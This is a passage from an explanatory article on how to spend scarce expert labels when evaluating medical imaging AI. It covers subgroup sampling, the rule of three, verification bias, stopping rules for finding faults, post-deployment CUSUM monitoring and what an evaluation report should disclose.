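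The hospital can fix this by labeling more scans from the small group. Measuring accuracy on children with a 5-point margin takes 139 labeled scans of children. A uniform sample would need nearly 2,800 labels to include that many, but the hospital can draw them directly if its records give each patient's age. With 300 test labels in total, 161 would remain for adults. The hospital would then compute overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy on children by 5% and the accuracy on adults by 95%, and the margin for overall accuracy would grow from 3.4 points to 4.4. Keeping it at 3.4 would take about 410 labels in total.

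Each further group of this kind needs its own labels, so the hospital should choose a few groups in advance. Testing fewer groups also reduces false alarms, a risk that *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, is designed to address. If the model is equally accurate in 20 groups, testing each for a difference at the usual 5% level gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 groups, this makes each confidence interval 54% wider, and restoring the original width takes about 2.4 times as many labels.

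Grouping patients by the hospital's records may also miss the largest gaps in the model's performance. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) grouped chest X-rays and images of skin lesions by features a neural network had learned, and found larger gaps in performance between these groups than between groups based on recorded details such as sex. The hospital could form such groups without labels, but it should confirm any bad result on fresh scans, because the worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is.

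### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the hospital is most worried about a serious failure, such as the model calling a scan with a large tumour healthy, and the 300 test scans contain none. If such failures affect a share p of all scans, the chance that n random scans contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

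(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact version for small trials in which no patient has a given side effect. If 300 labels show no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 200 serious failures in the hospital's archive. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 random labels with no failures, three times the hospital's budget.

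The limit is even weaker for failures that can happen only on some scans. If 30 of the 300 test scans show disease and the model finds all 30, the hospital has shown only that the model misses fewer than about 10% of diseased scans.

The hospital can find more failures by sampling more heavily where they are likely, and it can still estimate the total if it knows each scan's chance of selection. Suppose a second model disagrees with the first on 1,000 scans. The hospital labels 150 of these at random and 150 of the other 19,000, and finds nine serious failures in the first group and none in the second. The estimate is 9/150 × 1,000, or 60 failures in the archive. If there were 60, a uniform sample of 300 scans would miss them all about 40% of the time.

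Targeted sampling is good for finding serious failures but poor for showing that there are none, because it leaves fewer labels for the other scans. Only 150 labels now cover those scans, so the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 2%, or 380 failures.

### When specialists check only flagged cases

Once the model is in use, specialists will check the scans it flags as diseased, which gives the hospital labels at no extra cost. These labels can't replace a random test. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 scans show disease, and the model flags 1,600 of these along with 900 healthy scans. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it finds, is 80%. Specialists who check only the 2,500 flagged scans learn that 64% of the flags are right, but they never see the 400 diseased scans the model missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

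Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It persists if specialists check a few unflagged cases and then analyse all the checked cases together. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
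|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, 50 of the 55 with disease had an abnormal scan, for an apparent sensitivity of 91%. The last column scales each group up to its full size, and sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%. This correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of their group.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few patients. Cronin and Vickers calculate that it would be 77% if the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cases of disease instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

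Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested a similar design on real patients. An algorithm at Duke University searched medical records for recurrent breast cancer. The researchers had already read every chart, so they could simulate a cheaper review and compare its results with those of the full review. Of 2,503 patients followed for three years, 108 had a recurrence, and the algorithm found 63% of them. The cheaper review covers all the flagged patients, about 136, and a random 125 of the others.

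Over 500 repetitions, this design gave an average sensitivity of 66%, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%. A sample of 125 unflagged charts contains only about two of the missed recurrences, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot. In separate simulations, ignoring the sampling design overstated sensitivity by 13 points and understated specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly classed as healthy) by 38 points. Choosing more of the unflagged charts from high-risk patients did not reliably help.

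Missed cases can also matter more than false alarms for research that relies on model-generated labels. The main example in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) estimates a treatment's effect from an LLM's labels. Correcting the missed cases removed all the bias in that estimate, while correcting the false alarms removed none.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better source of truth for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An evaluation has this problem if a specialist checks the scans the model flagged but the evaluators accept the original radiology report for the rest.

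Evaluations of deployed systems run into these problems because expert time is scarce. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, studied a commercial detector of brain bleeds on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. They considered manual verification by experts prohibitive, so they used LLMs to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the LLMs and the detector disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that this selection biased the evaluation set, and that the radiologists who wrote the reports had seen the detector's results. The procedure would be unlikely to find a bleed that both the detector and the original radiologist missed.

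Voluntary feedback is no substitute for a random sample either. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that clinicians at one site rated 14.9% of an AI system's reports over 13 weeks, and that 78.1% of the ratings were positive. The approval rate across all reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, depending on what clinicians thought of the ones they did not rate.

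### Finding faults and estimating their rate

Sometimes testers want to find as many mistakes as possible so that developers can fix them. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop buying labels. Let c be the cost of a label and v the value of finding a fault, an input the model gets wrong. Another label is worth buying only if the chance that it reveals a fault is above c/v. At $1 per label and $20 per fault, that threshold is 5%.

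The method starts by labeling the inputs on which the model is least certain. It stops when the share of mistakes the model made on the latest 20 labeled inputs falls below a threshold. In one experiment, a model made 1,196 mistakes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The method stopped after 2,348 labels and had found 945 of the mistakes, or 79%.

These labels can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy. The method deliberately looked where mistakes were likely, so 40% of the labelled images were faults, while the model's true error rate was 12%. The share of faults among the last 20 labels is also a poor estimate of what remains. It was zero, because even one fault would have made it 5%, yet 251 faults remained among the other 7,652 images. Reweighting the labels can't produce an estimate either, because the method never selects images at random.

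The search is also least likely to find mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because they are at the bottom of the list. For a hospital, these may be the most dangerous mistakes.

The stopping rule is crude. Shen and colleagues found that thresholds from 1% to 5% all gave the same stopping point, which they attribute to sharp drops in the fault rate. The simpler explanation is that, with 20 labels, these thresholds all require 20 correct answers in a row. Waiting for 50 in a row found 90% of the faults and gave a higher net value on the study's measure ($18,272 against $16,552).

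A team that wants both the faults and their rate can follow the search with a random sample of the images that are left. In this example, labelling 300 of the remaining 7,652 images at random would find about ten faults. Scaling that count up to all 7,652 images and adding the 945 known faults gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Using all 2,648 labels for a random sample instead would lower the standard error slightly, to 0.6 points, but would find only about 320 faults.

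### Change after deployment

A test result can also go out of date. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe several changes that can cause this. The scans may look different because the hospital has bought a new scanner, or the disease may have become more common. Doctors may also have changed what they count as disease, so the same scan now gets a different label. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

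Software can detect some of these changes without labels. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used to predict which patients would need hospital care. In March 2023, laboratories began using a new kit for one blood test, which gradually shifted one of the model's 48 inputs. Monitoring detected the shift within months. The input seems to have had little influence on the predictions, so the alarm did not mean the model had become worse. Checking whether accuracy has changed requires new labels.

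The hospital could have a specialist label 50 random new scans every month, whether or not the model flagged them. One month's audit has a margin of error of about 8 points at 90% accuracy, so it can reveal only a very large drop. Comparing each month's 95% interval with the original accuracy would also carry about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart uses the labels better by adding up evidence from month to month. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such charts for random audits in which clinicians check an LLM judge. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, the hospital could start a score at zero, add 6 for each mistake and subtract 1 for each correct answer, without letting the score fall below zero. It would investigate when the score reached 35. Mistakes count for more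 because they are twice as likely at the higher error rate, while correct answers are only slightly less likely.

If the error rate stays at 10%, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 1,700 labels, or nearly three years. If the error rate rises to 20%, the alarm comes after about 73 labels on average, or six weeks. A rise of 2 or 3 points would take much longer to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes another method, which combines a few audit labels with model predictions. It detected harmful changes sooner than monitoring with the labels alone.

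The audits would use 600 labels a year, twice as many as the original test set, and the hospital's budget of 1,000 does not cover them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes to write the marking criteria for one case, which cost $29.50 at $100 an hour. If each label cost the same, the audits would cost $17,700 a year. *FLARE* (Idoko, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that vendors often calculate the return on medical AI from the cost of deploying the algorithm alone, leaving out clinicians' evaluations and continuous monitoring.

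The hospital can recover part of this cost by using each audit label first to test the current model and then to train the next one. Pizzorno (2026) did this in *Correction as Annotation* with medieval Latin inventories from Marseille. In each of nine rounds, a model analysed about 200 new sentences, chosen without regard to its predictions. An expert corrected them, and the next model was trained with the corrected sentences added to its data. The share of words and punctuation marks that needed correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, so progress could be measured without a separate test set. The corrections took 33 hours in total. But an expert who starts from the model's answers may overlook some of its mistakes, so the hospital's specialist should read each audit scan before seeing the model's answer.

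### Scarce expert labels in wildlife monitoring

Ecologists face the same choices when they use models to find animals in sound recordings and camera-trap pictures. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* covers 164 studies and calls a study "budget-complete" only if it counts the labels needed for validation as well as training. Few if any of the studies meet this standard. Across seven that compared active learning with random sampling, the average reported saving in training labels was 64%. Most of the evidence comes from datasets that already had labels, so it does not show how much it would cost to evaluate a model at a new site.

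The missing labels can change an ecological conclusion. Suppose a rare bird calls 100 times a week in a forest and 100 times in a wetland, and a model detects 80% of the calls in the forest but only 50% in the wetland. An ecologist comparing the model's counts of 80 and 50 could conclude that the wetland has far fewer birds. Dividing both counts by the average detection rate of 65% gives 123 and 77, so the false difference remains.

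The review therefore calls for error rates for each relevant site, season and species. Measuring a detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes between 60 and 100 known calls, so 20 sites in four seasons would need roughly 5,000 to 8,000. A programme that cannot label that many could group similar sites, or limit its conclusions to the places where experts have checked the model.

### What an evaluation report should state

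Readers can judge an accuracy figure only if they know where the labels came from. The hospital could give the necessary details in a short table:

| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Labels by purpose | 600 for training, 100 for validation, 300 for testing; 50 more each month for audits |
| How the hospital chose the scans | Training scans by uncertainty; validation, test and audit scans uniformly at random |
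| Who labelled them | One specialist, who did not see the model's answers |
| Result and 95% interval | All patients: 270 of 300 right, 86.1% to 92.9%. Children: 13 of 15 right, 62% to 96%. No serious failures, so the rate is probably below 1% |
| Uses of the test set | One, after the hospital had fixed the model |

If the hospital used unequal selection probabilities, it should keep them with the data because, as *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* points out, archives last longer than models. Anyone who reuses the labels for a later model needs to know that they are not a random sample.

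The choice of labeller can change a study's conclusion as well as the measured accuracy. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people diagnosed the same images with and without AI help. Without it, they scored 60.4% against the dataset's original labels and 78.4% against labels from independent radiologists. The second figure leaves out images that the radiologists found ambiguous, which explains part of the increase. AI help seemed to improve accuracy with the original labels, but the researchers found no clear benefit with the radiologists' labels.

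An evaluation report should also say what the labellers saw. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from ten institutions took part, and three of them reviewed each X-ray independently. They saw labels that an LLM had extracted from the original radiology report and were asked whether they agreed. Because the paper discloses this, readers can allow for the possibility that the suggested labels influenced the answers.

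The interval should be reported with the number of cases and the method used to calculate it. André and colleagues found that a reliable interval can require from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending partly on the performance measure.

Test labels become validation labels once somebody changes the model in response to the test result. The report should therefore include how many times anyone has used the test set and what they changed afterwards.
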